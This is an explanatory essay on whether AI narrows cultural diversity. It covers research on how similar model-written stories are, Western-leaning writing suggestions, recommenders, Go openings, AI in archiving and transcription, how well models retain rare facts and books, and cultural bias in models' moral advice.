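In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that using several models would produce much more varied stories than using one. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen produced an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

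These figures look extreme because answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. The researchers therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them were above 0.8.

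In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a setting intended to make answers more varied. So some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests. Jiang and colleagues are also more cautious in their current text, where they describe the 0.1 figure as only a guide to the scale.

It is also unclear how varied people's answers would have been. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80% of their own models' metaphors for time used a river, as did 90% of the answers that Jiang's group shared with them. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer's group tried to collect human answers online but gave up on using them because it suspected that most participants had used a language model.

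Li and colleagues did compare the model with people, and the difference between 0.81 and 0.47 is hard to attribute to the prompt alone. But they tested only four prompts and one old model, and they made its word choice somewhat less random than the default. The difference may be smaller or larger for current models.

### Ways to restore some variety

Rewording a request can make AI answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings with fifteen models and twelve topics. Telling the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of the embeddings' spread. Among answers that had a clear idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

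Whether the models produced more ideas is less certain. One way to count them is the effective number, which is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety. If each idea i makes up a share pᵢ of the answers, then:

effective number = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four ideas are equally common, their effective number is 4. If one makes up 97% of the answers and the others 1% each, it is only about 1.2. The poet instruction raised the effective number of ideas from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so much of the added variety may have been in wording.

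People can also edit what AI gives them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could consult GPT-5 mini as they wished. The AI's first drafts, many of which began with something like "I woke up in", were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts participants submitted. Editing therefore restored much of the variety, but by most measures the submitted texts were still less varied than those of people who had worked alone.

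Jo and Raghavan also offered half of the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among people using AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. Stories also tended to be more varied, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants offered the originality bonus still used the AI but copied less of its text. Those who copied little wrote stories about as varied as those by people without AI, though they may have been more independent writers to begin with. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more, so copying could increase if such experience becomes common.

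The stage at which people take part also matters. When Li and colleagues had a person write the plan and left the rest to AI, the stories were more varied than the all-AI ones and judges rated them just as highly. When people did the revising, variety also rose but the ratings fell.

Some evidence suggests that AI can make stories less alike. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), where stories passed through networks of writers over many rounds, the AI-only networks had the highest average diversity (0.88) and the human-only networks the lowest (0.82). But diversity fell over time in the AI-only networks and rose in the mixed ones, which started near the human level and ended as the most diverse. A short experiment can therefore give the wrong idea of how diverse a mixed group's stories will become.

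### Whose style do writers move towards?

If everyone's writing becomes more alike, some people's writing may have to change more than others'. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had always lived in the country where they were born. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then wrote an email asking a boss for leave. As they typed, some saw suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept by pressing one key.

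| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program identified the writer's country, all texts | 91% | 84% |
| How often it did so for emails alone | 83% | 60% |
| Indian writers who chose an Indian celebrity | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indian writers who chose sushi as their favourite food | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

The most striking result is for emails, where the program was right about 60% of the AI-assisted ones. That is only slightly better than the 55% it would have got by always guessing "Indian", because Indian participants wrote 36 of the 65. Emails asking for leave mention few festivals or foods, so the AI had probably changed the style as well as the subject. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the result, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

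Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI suggestions moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing more than they moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing, but both effects were small. The data on food and celebrity choices came from too few people to prove much.

One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday. A participant writing without AI explained that Malabar-style biryani uses nutmeg and comes with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one who used AI wrote that the dish had "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate this difference, so we can't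 judge from them how common it was.

GPT-4o suggested pizza, sushi and Christmas until the writer typed something recognisably Indian, and only then made Indian suggestions. So a tradition can be available in a model and still reach only people who already know enough to mention it.

### Changes in published writing, speech and music

It is harder to tell what AI has changed outside experiments, because researchers don't decide who uses it and for what. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 to 2025. Dashes and the words "significant", "crucial" and "showcase", all of which language models are thought to favour, became much more common from 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The list of the most frequent words also began to change faster from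 year to year.

The total vocabulary, however, grew somewhat faster than before, and Bentley and colleagues conclude that language models do not appear to be reducing the diversity of words in these abstracts. But larger collections contain more different words. Under Heaps' law, a collection of N words contains roughly aN^b different words. With b at 0.54, their figure for a separate sample of human writing, doubling the amount of text adds about 45% to the vocabulary. Their regressions adjust for the year but not for the number of abstracts, so some of the growth may come from scientists publishing more. Individual abstracts could also become more alike while the vocabulary of the whole collection grows.

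The change seems to have reached speech too. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Some of those speakers may have been reading scripts they had written with AI.

AI-generated music made up a large share of new uploads to the streaming service Deezer in late 2025, but very little of what people listened to. Deezer said in November that it received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, just over a third of all new uploads. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer considered most of those streams fraudulent.

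### How recommenders choose among works

With so many songs uploaded, listeners depend on something to choose for them. A typical recommender predicts how likely a person is to play each song, based on their past choices and those of people with similar histories, and puts the most likely songs at the top. When few people have played a song, the system has little data for that prediction.

Bentley and colleagues describe a general model of choice that helps to show what is at stake. The chance that someone picks item i is proportional to

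pᵢ^J × e^(βUᵢ)

where pᵢ is the item's present share of choices and Uᵢ is how good it is. β measures how well people can judge this, and J measures how much popularity counts. If J is 1 and β is 0, people copy at random, as in the earlier example of young people learning songs. If J is larger than 1, popular items gain at the expense of the rest. Suppose two equally good songs have 60% and 40% of plays and J is 2. The first song's share then rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. A recommender that promotes whatever is already popular raises J. One that is good at matching songs to particular listeners could instead help a rare song find the few people who would like it.

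In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported a field experiment on personalised podcast recommendations at Spotify. Users who received them played 29% more podcasts than those who were shown the most popular ones. The variety of podcasts each person played fell by about 12%, but the variety across all users rose by about 6%. This is roughly the reverse of what happened with AI story ideas. With personalised recommendations, a small tradition might keep its audience, but outsiders would be less likely to come across it.

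Recommenders can also connect people who would otherwise never see one another's work. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) describes a computer model in which culture accumulated fastest when people learned both from their own contacts and through an algorithm. The algorithm mattered more when people had fewer contacts. Because it was deliberately simplistic, the result isn't evidence about real recommenders, though it is a reason to study them.

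### Learning from better players

The best-known evidence against growing uniformity is that human Go players found new moves after superhuman programs such as AlphaGo appeared. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that this novelty was associated with better decisions. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment by the same group, in which Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

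Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and found a smaller change. Of the 256 pairs of opening moves recorded, eight account for 90% of games, and the overall variety is equivalent to about 11 equally common pairs. Variety was lowest in 1996 and 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when the superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but change soon returned to its earlier pace, and no major new family of openings appeared. Shin and Beheim could both be right, because players can try new moves within a familiar opening.

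Go players had also abandoned many traditions long before they could learn from machines. One family of openings, common in Japan for centuries, has virtually disappeared. More than half of the continuations people played before 1945 are now extinct. One reason is that tournaments began giving the second player extra points, which made some old strategies less attractive. But the game records still exist, and a few rare openings that had vanished by the early 2000s have come back since superhuman programs arrived.

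People seem more likely to keep what a machine teaches them when the benefit is clear. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, gave 177 people puzzles in which they chose a route through a network, gaining or losing points at every step. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even if later gains would more than make up for it. The players formed chains of eight, and each saw the previous player's route before choosing their own. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm that readily accepted early losses. The next person usually scored higher as a result, but the improvement soon disappeared down the chain. Players were less accurate when copying routes that went against their own inclinations.

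By contrast, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* found that people in nine of the fifteen populations that began with machines still used the machines' strategy in the last generation. Only one of the fifteen human-only populations discovered it. The task again required people to accept early losses, but the strategy now led to much larger rewards, whereas the earlier experiment's algorithm was no better overall than a person. Learners could also see several players' scores before choosing whom to copy, and about 87% chose the highest scorer. Learners in the earlier experiment had no choice of teacher.

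We can't learn much about art from either experiment, because listeners have no numerical score to show which of two ballads is worth learning.

### Does less variety mean lost traditions?

Most of these experiments measured only how varied new works were. Writing a story with GPT-4's help did not make anyone forget an older one, and other metaphors for time remain in books even though models keep comparing it to a river. The changes in scientific abstracts look more like a change of fashion than a loss. Go players did stop using older traditions, but mostly for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

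The study of Indian and American writers comes closest to showing AI weakening an older tradition, but participants who left Laxmi out of their essays presumably still know who she is. The greater risk is to people who learn about Diwali from such essays. If one essay in ten mentioned a custom, someone who read twenty essays would have an 88% chance of coming across it. If AI suggestions reduced the share to one in fifty, the chance would fall to 33%, even if nobody deleted a record or gave up the custom. A child whose family celebrates Diwali would learn the custom anyway, but a grandchild of emigrants who knows the festival mainly from reading might not, and neither might a later model trained on the same essays.

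## Can archives that depend on AI keep what few people ask for?

A grandchild who knows Diwali only from bland essays could still learn more from an archive if it had kept something few people wanted. Suppose someone offers a county archive the only copy of a notebook in which a fisherman wrote down dialect songs in the 1890s. For anyone to sing from it in 2090, archivists have to accept it, copy it, store the copy, describe it and help a reader find it, and the reader has to understand it. AI can help with nearly all of this, but the songs can be lost at any step.

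### Choosing what to keep

Archivists turn down much of what people offer them, without knowing what later readers will want. Krzyzanowski (2025), in *What We Choose to Remember*, points out that medieval scribes saw no reason to write down popular drinking songs or how many bags of barley would buy a sheep, though historians would now treasure both. Historians know more about daily life in ancient Sumer than in many later periods because the Sumerians wrote on clay, which lasted even after they threw it away.

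Software can go through millions of emails or photographs that no archivist has time to review, and suggest which to keep. But if it learns from past requests, it will probably reject a notebook that readers want only about once in fifty years. Ten years of records have an 82% chance of containing no request for that notebook, in which case the software cannot distinguish it from one that nobody will ever want.

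AI companies also select text when they filter it for training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models' recall of rare facts, using material drawn from text that such filters leave out. So at least some of the rejected text contains facts worth having.

### Making a copy

AI has made it much quicker to turn old handwriting into searchable text. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report, describes a project in Paris to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. Another team has trained a system to read 14,600 pages of notaries' minutes from Notre-Dame cathedral, written in medieval Latin full of abbreviations. The project's leader, Julie Claustre, thinks transcribing them by hand would take several decades. The minutes have already revealed details of the cathedral's building work and its care of abandoned children.

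The Notre-Dame system reads between 88% and 94% of characters correctly. If errors were random, it would read an eight-letter surname correctly between 36% and 61% of the time. A search for the exact spelling would therefore miss many of the people named in the minutes, though software that accepts near matches would find more of them.

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonised hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum, and unrolling them risks destroying them. Researchers instead X-ray a scroll, use a computer to trace and flatten its layers, and train a model to recognise faint signs of ink. In June 2026 researchers in Italy announced that they had unrolled an entire scroll this way for the first time, and that it contained a philosophical work on ethics. The winners of the 2023 Vesuvius Challenge, a competition to read the scrolls, had used models that searched tiny patches for ink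 and were not trained to read Greek. A model trained to read Greek might have supplied plausible words that were never on the papyrus.

Scanning can also destroy the original. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, according to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company's contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that this was fair use, partly because each file replaced a paper copy and Anthropic did not pass the files on.

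Cutting up a novel to scan it makes no difference to preservation when thousands of other copies exist. But if only five copies of a local history survive, cutting one up destroys a fifth of them, and the scan that replaces it is kept in a private collection that no reader can visit. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Anthropic sought out rare books, but a company buying in bulk might not notice that it had bought one.

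#### Web pages

Much recent writing never existed on paper. To save it, libraries rely on crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. The non-profit Internet Archive has used them since 1996 to collect dated copies of pages, which anyone can look up in its Wayback Machine. The digital-rights group EFF says these copies are often the only reliable record of how a news story first appeared, because publishers edit and remove stories.

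News publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive's crawlers because they fear that AI companies will take articles from its collection. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) found that several large American newspaper chains were doing this. According to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, 382 sites in Deck and Tameez's sample were blocking the crawlers in May 2026, over 50% more than in January. Most were local or regional papers, whose stories are less likely than national news to survive anywhere else.

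There is little evidence so far that AI companies take articles through the Internet Archive. No publisher had confirmed a case to Deck and Tameez. Robert Hahn of *The Guardian* told them that the Archive's interface for other programs would be an obvious target, but called the Wayback Machine "less risky". Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* reproduces his remarks. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, points to controls against large-scale extraction.

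Publishers usually block a crawler by naming it in a file called robots.txt, which works only if the crawler's owner respects it. AI companies often don't, according to heise online, whereas the Internet Archive appears to be complying in these cases, so the blocks may be more effective at stopping the archive than at stopping the companies. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the news site *Stat*, wrote in a post quoted by Nieman Lab that the situation "absolutely sucks" but is "also rational."

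Publishers can archive their own sites, but a reader who suspects a newspaper of quietly changing a story needs a copy the newspaper does not control. A small paper that closes may also leave no archive.

AI companies' crawlers can also overload the sites of museums and libraries. Michael Weinberg surveyed 43 people at such institutions in 2025 for the GLAM-E Lab, which studies access to cultural collections. Thirty-nine reported a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of them blamed bots collecting training data. People with overloaded sites were probably more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't show how common the problem is. Tori Noble notes in Techdirt that bots can take sites offline and that some owners cannot afford to upgrade. An archive that responds by requiring a login will also turn away people who might have found the notebook by chance.

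### Can a model store the notebook?

How well a model retains something depends heavily on how often its training text repeated it. A model that has learned from the collection may therefore be a poor substitute for it, even though the model's weights fit on a few disks and it can answer in seconds questions that might take a librarian days.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that language models of the time answered questions more accurately when more training documents covered the answer. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. They then removed the relevant documents for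 some questions and trained a smaller model without them. Its accuracy dropped most on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that repetition was a cause of the higher accuracy.

An earlier projection that a model would need about a quintillion weights to match people on rare questions now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, separating facts that a model had not stored from those it had stored but could not produce when asked. To check whether a fact was stored, they gave the model the passage leading up to it and asked the model to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts.

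Producing them was harder, especially if few people read the page they came from. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with time to reason | about 83% | about 96% |

This is encouraging for Wikipedia's less popular pages, but the notebook is much more obscure than any of them. The storage test also typically supplied about 100 words of the original article, whereas someone who has lost the notebook cannot type in part of a song to recover the rest.

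Longer answers contain more statements that readers could not rely on. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked models to write about rivers, natural disasters and cars, and used a program to check each statement against Wikipedia. The program confirmed 74 to 88% of GPT-5's statements about popular subjects, but only 50 to 63% about obscure ones. Some of the unconfirmed statements may have been true, since Wikipedia has less information about obscure subjects. The test left out the most obscure subjects. Of the 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, only 17,783 had more than a very short English article.

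*Beyond Questions* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave only 24% of the known facts about the least popular subjects, compared with 39% for the most popular. About 75 to 79% of its statements were correct, however popular the subject was. Omitting facts does less harm than inventing them if the reader knows to look elsewhere. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models' failures on rare knowledge often look like fluent answers.

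Models may also lack details about famous subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models recalled the names of more prominent institutions better, but prominence helped much less with founding dates. Each fact seems to need enough mentions of its own. A model could therefore contain a good deal of information about Shetland but not a particular song from Foula.

#### Books that models know by heart

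Exact wording is harder to retain than facts, with some striking exceptions. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on fourteen models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a book and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. The test is demanding because the probabilities multiply, so a model that gives every correct token a 90% probability will get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the chance was at least 0.1%.

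Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The researchers prompted it with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and got it to write out the whole *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word. It could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist* in short passages, but less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

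Meta had trained the model on all of these books, so including a text in the training data doesn't ensure that a model can reproduce it. Repetition elsewhere on the web probably explains part of the difference. Models from several companies could reproduce famous lines from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, for example. Llama was therefore most useful as an archive for books that already exist in millions of copies. Longer prompts raised the extractable share of *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, but each prompt contained 800 tokens of the novel.

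Copyright law also gives developers a reason to reduce memorisation. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model which has memorised a book might count as a copy of it, and note that removing duplicates from the training data affects how much a model memorises. An archivist trying to help a model learn the fisherman's songs would want to include them many times. Copyright would rarely prevent this for songs from the 1890s, but an automatic duplicate filter might still remove the extra copies.

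### Describing it and finding it again

Keeping the documents and letting the model consult them is safer. In this method, called retrieval, a program searches a collection and the model answers from the passages the program finds. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models the right paragraph from Wikipedia, the models were most accurate on the rarest questions. Using a keyword search to find passages also helped most with rare questions, although the search was slightly better at finding passages about common facts.

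A search can find only what someone has transcribed or described. AI could write a fuller catalogue entry for every box that now has one line, but the entries might be as bland as the AI-assisted essays on Diwali. An entry like "Traditional songs about fishing and the sea" would be accurate but wouldn't help someone looking for a song about a particular lost boat. That person needs names, places and first lines, which a catalogue can include if archivists ask for them and check them.

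Readers may also know only what a song is about, not its title or who wrote it down. Calderon and colleagues found that models are worse at working backwards from such details. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when they reversed it. But reversed questions were only slightly harder when models could choose from several possible answers. Having a search program suggest likely songs would probably work better than asking a model to name the right one from memory.

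According to *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the most advanced models increasingly converge on standard answers to common questions. This is convenient for facts with one right answer, but some readers will want every version of a song. Someone who asks a chatbot for a ballad may get one version and never learn that an archive has three others.

### Making sense of it

A difficult text can go unread for centuries because nobody has time to work on it. An online archive held a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which broke the cipher in six hours. Church needed to learn very little about codes or the period, and told AFP that AI mostly brings "persistence". Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, says that people using AI have solved most of the list since mid-September 2026.

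*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a case that needed even less human direction. Carter Leffer asked the model to try any of the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine. The model chose one, guessed that the place name Rosenow occurred twice in it, wrote its own simulator of the machine and tested keys until it found the right one.

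Little-used works have mostly lacked attention, and these models can provide some kinds of attention with little human effort. A program can work on Napoleonic letters overnight even if nobody loves them, but somebody has to put the letter online first. Ciphers are also unusually suitable because a wrong key normally produces gibberish. The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, thinks models do best when experts have identified a problem, the sources are fully digitised, and an answer can be proved right or wrong. A translation of the fisherman's dialect is harder to check because it might sound convincing and still be mistaken.

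AI could also discourage the people who find such puzzles and check the answers. Tomokiyo is pleased about the solutions but uneasy about how easily they came, and a fellow code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." If hobbyists lose interest, fewer people may post new ciphers.

AI models can suggest the missing letters in damaged inscriptions. In 2022 Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues tested their model Ithaca by hiding letters in Greek inscriptions whose text they knew. Historians alone restored 25% of the gaps correctly, the model 62%, and historians working with the model 72%. This works because many inscriptions follow set formulas, so hundreds of decrees may contain the phrase missing from another. A model like this will probably do worst with an unusual name or a phrase that occurs nowhere else. Readers therefore need to know which letters are suggestions, and editors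 of inscriptions already mark restored letters.

Machine-written text can also mislead people trying to understand a small language. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, and machine translation later added more errors. In 2025 Wehr asked Wikipedia's language committee to close the edition, and it agreed, as Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review*.

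Wikipedia can be one of the largest collections of text in a small language, so developers train translation programs on it. Contributors may then use those programs to write more articles. If speakers have written 1,000 articles and others add 4,000 bad translations, four-fifths of the articles the next program learns from are unreliable. A reader who relied on that program in 2090 might take the fisherman's genuine dialect words for mistakes.

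### What it costs to keep a notebook

Photographs of the notebook's pages might take up 200 megabytes. Amazon charges about a dollar a month for a terabyte (a million megabytes) of its slowest storage, so keeping the photographs for a century would cost 24 cents. Paying an archivist $30 an hour to spend two hours checking the transcription and writing a catalogue entry would cost $60, or 250 times as much. AI can reduce that cost by producing a first draft, but someone who knows the dialect still has to check it.

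Real archives spend more on preservation than this comparison suggests. David Rosenthal, an engineer who helped start the digital preservation programme LOCKSS at Stanford, summarised earlier studies as finding that about half of archives' costs went on acquiring and preparing material, a third on preserving it and a sixth on giving people access. Preservation costs more than the disk space alone because people also have to replace equipment, check files and move them to new systems. MySpace lost millions of songs during one such move.

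File formats also go out of use. Krzyzanowski still has documents from old versions of Word and FrameMaker with "no hope of reading" them. AI might help, since a model that can write an Enigma simulator could probably write a converter for an old file format. The converter would be easier to write if someone had kept a description of the format.

Cheap storage therefore removes one reason to throw the notebook away, but it doesn't fund the work of making the songs findable or explaining what they mean. The songs could survive for a century in a file called "scan_0417" without anyone knowing they were there.

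### Separate copies and marks of origin

Medieval manuscripts became rarer after people stopped copying them, but a digital archive can keep replacing lost copies. Suppose the archive has three copies of a work, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and staff replace failed copies before the next year begins. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million in any year and about 0.01% over a century.

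A bankruptcy, a faulty software update or a stolen password could destroy every copy in the same system at once. Even if the chance of this is one in a thousand each year, the risk over a century is nearly 10%. A fourth copy in the same system would hardly change that, but a copy at another institution, with different software and staff, could reduce the risk to about 0.1%. An AI agent with permission to delete every copy would create the same kind of shared risk, even if it rarely made mistakes.

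Independent copies also help show whether someone has changed a text. So does a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. If several institutions publish the notebook's hash when it arrives, a reader in 2090 can check that the file hasn't changed. A provenance mark adds a signed statement of who made the file, when and with what tools. Companies including Adobe and Microsoft have developed a standard for such marks, called C2PA. Neither a hash nor a mark proves that the songs were genuine, so readers still have to trust whoever vouched for them.

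Suppose that by 2090 a search for songs in the fisherman's dialect finds twenty machine-made imitations for every genuine song. A song picked at random from the results has about a 5% chance of being genuine. If 80% of genuine songs and 0.1% of imitations carry a trusted archive's mark, a marked song has about a 98% chance of being genuine. But the chance for an unmarked song falls to about 1%, even though a fifth of the genuine songs are unmarked.

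The unmarked songs would probably include many from families and small archives that never had the money or equipment to mark them. Laboratories can examine an old notebook's paper and ink for signs of its age, which is a good reason to keep the notebook after scanning it.

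## Can moral traditions survive when people turn to AI for moral advice?

Suppose the fisherman who wrote down the dialect songs also recorded his village's rule that every boat gives a tenth of its catch to the families of drowned men. An archive can keep the written rule as safely as the songs, but the custom will disappear if crews stop handing over fish.

### What a written rule leaves out

Moral heritage consists of the norms, virtues, arguments and exemplary stories that a community hands down. A norm needs a group to hold it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes norms as shared expectations that grow out of everyday dealings and that people then enforce on one another. Suppose a rule that crews give away a tenth of what they bring in costs one crew £20 a week, and each household that believes in the rule would withdraw £1 a week of help and trade if the crew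 broke it. With 30 such households, the crew would lose £30 by breaking the rule, so even a selfish crew does better to follow it. With 19, it would lose only £19, so it saves money by stopping, and other crews may then stop too, even if everyone still knows the rule by heart.

Children learn a rule like this by watching adults keep it, and they notice things that nobody writes down, such as whether a crew leaves the fish quietly at the door or makes a show of it. Somebody also has to decide whether the rule covers a man who drowned while drunk or a partner he never married, and what a salaried worker on a fish farm owes. For more than a thousand years, rabbis have answered such questions about Jewish law in writings called responsa. In the twentieth century, they had to decide whether switching on an electric light counts as kindling a fire on the Sabbath. Someone who asks a chatbot instead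 may get a good answer, but no rabbi gains practice in judging, and the community may never hear of the question.

In *Care of the Dead*, Ford, Foster and Martel (2025) imagine a cellist who practises sonatas by the eighteenth-century composer Luigi Boccherini every night. By playing, she learns things that aren't in the score, such as why a passage feels awkward and which fingering makes it easier, and gradually learns what felt comfortable in Boccherini's hands. Phil Ford, who is a Buddhist, lights incense at a family altar before an evening of games or films so that the dead can join in. He doesn't wait to be sure that they notice, because in this view people come to understand such a practice by doing it.

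The essay also claims that the ideas of the dead are literally alive, since they persist and reproduce through brains and paper, much as a virus does through cells. The point about practice doesn't depend on that claim. The cellist brings a trained body to the score, and Ford brings a sense of obligation to some framed photographs. A chatbot can explain the fishermen's rule and even argue for it, but it has no catch to share and no neighbours who would think less of it for not sharing.

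### Whose moral views do models reproduce?

A chatbot's advice might support a tradition if it resembled what members of that tradition would say. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two other language models rated the 840 answers on a scale from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local answers to the World Values Survey, a large international poll, would suggest. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey would suggest.

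The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. Jeripity Venkata compared the advice on arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce, for example, and the two raters agreed only moderately. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the Japanese result might come from old stereotypes in the training text, but it might also come from a mismatch between the dilemmas and the survey.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) avoided this mismatch by giving GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the survey's own questions in the survey's own languages. The questions asked how justifiable it is to do things such as take a bribe or get a divorce. The model's answers varied with the language, but they matched local opinion best in Western countries and made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion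 and divorce clustered around typical Western views. The paper contradicts itself about whether the model was stricter or more lenient on these subjects than people outside the West, but the differences between countries were clearly smaller in the model's answers than in the survey. The differences on political violence were larger than in the survey.

Asking a model in the local language does little to bring out local values. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the survey to four models, covering 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the gap between a model's answer and local opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each way of asking reduced the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the gap grew.

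| Model | Local language only | Answering as a person from the country | Predicting how such a person would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

When GPT-5.4 had to predict a local person's answer, its gap fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Models therefore contain more information about local morals than their ordinary answers show, especially on religion and gender roles. But people who want advice usually ask what they should do, not what people in their village would say.

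Other studies suggest that a model's answers in a language are a poor guide to the morals of the people who speak it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models generally matched human judgements best in English, even when people had made those judgements in another language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the question, but did not detect a link between these shifts and the values of that language's speakers. The study covered only 16 languages, too few to rule out a link. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) adds that most such research cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the language the model reasons in.

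The answers also depend on how someone tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts often changed with the narrator's point of view. They changed most with the format of the question, such as whether the model had to give its verdict before or after explaining it. So some of what researchers measure as a model's moral outlook may come from how they format the questions.

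### Does the advice change people's judgements?

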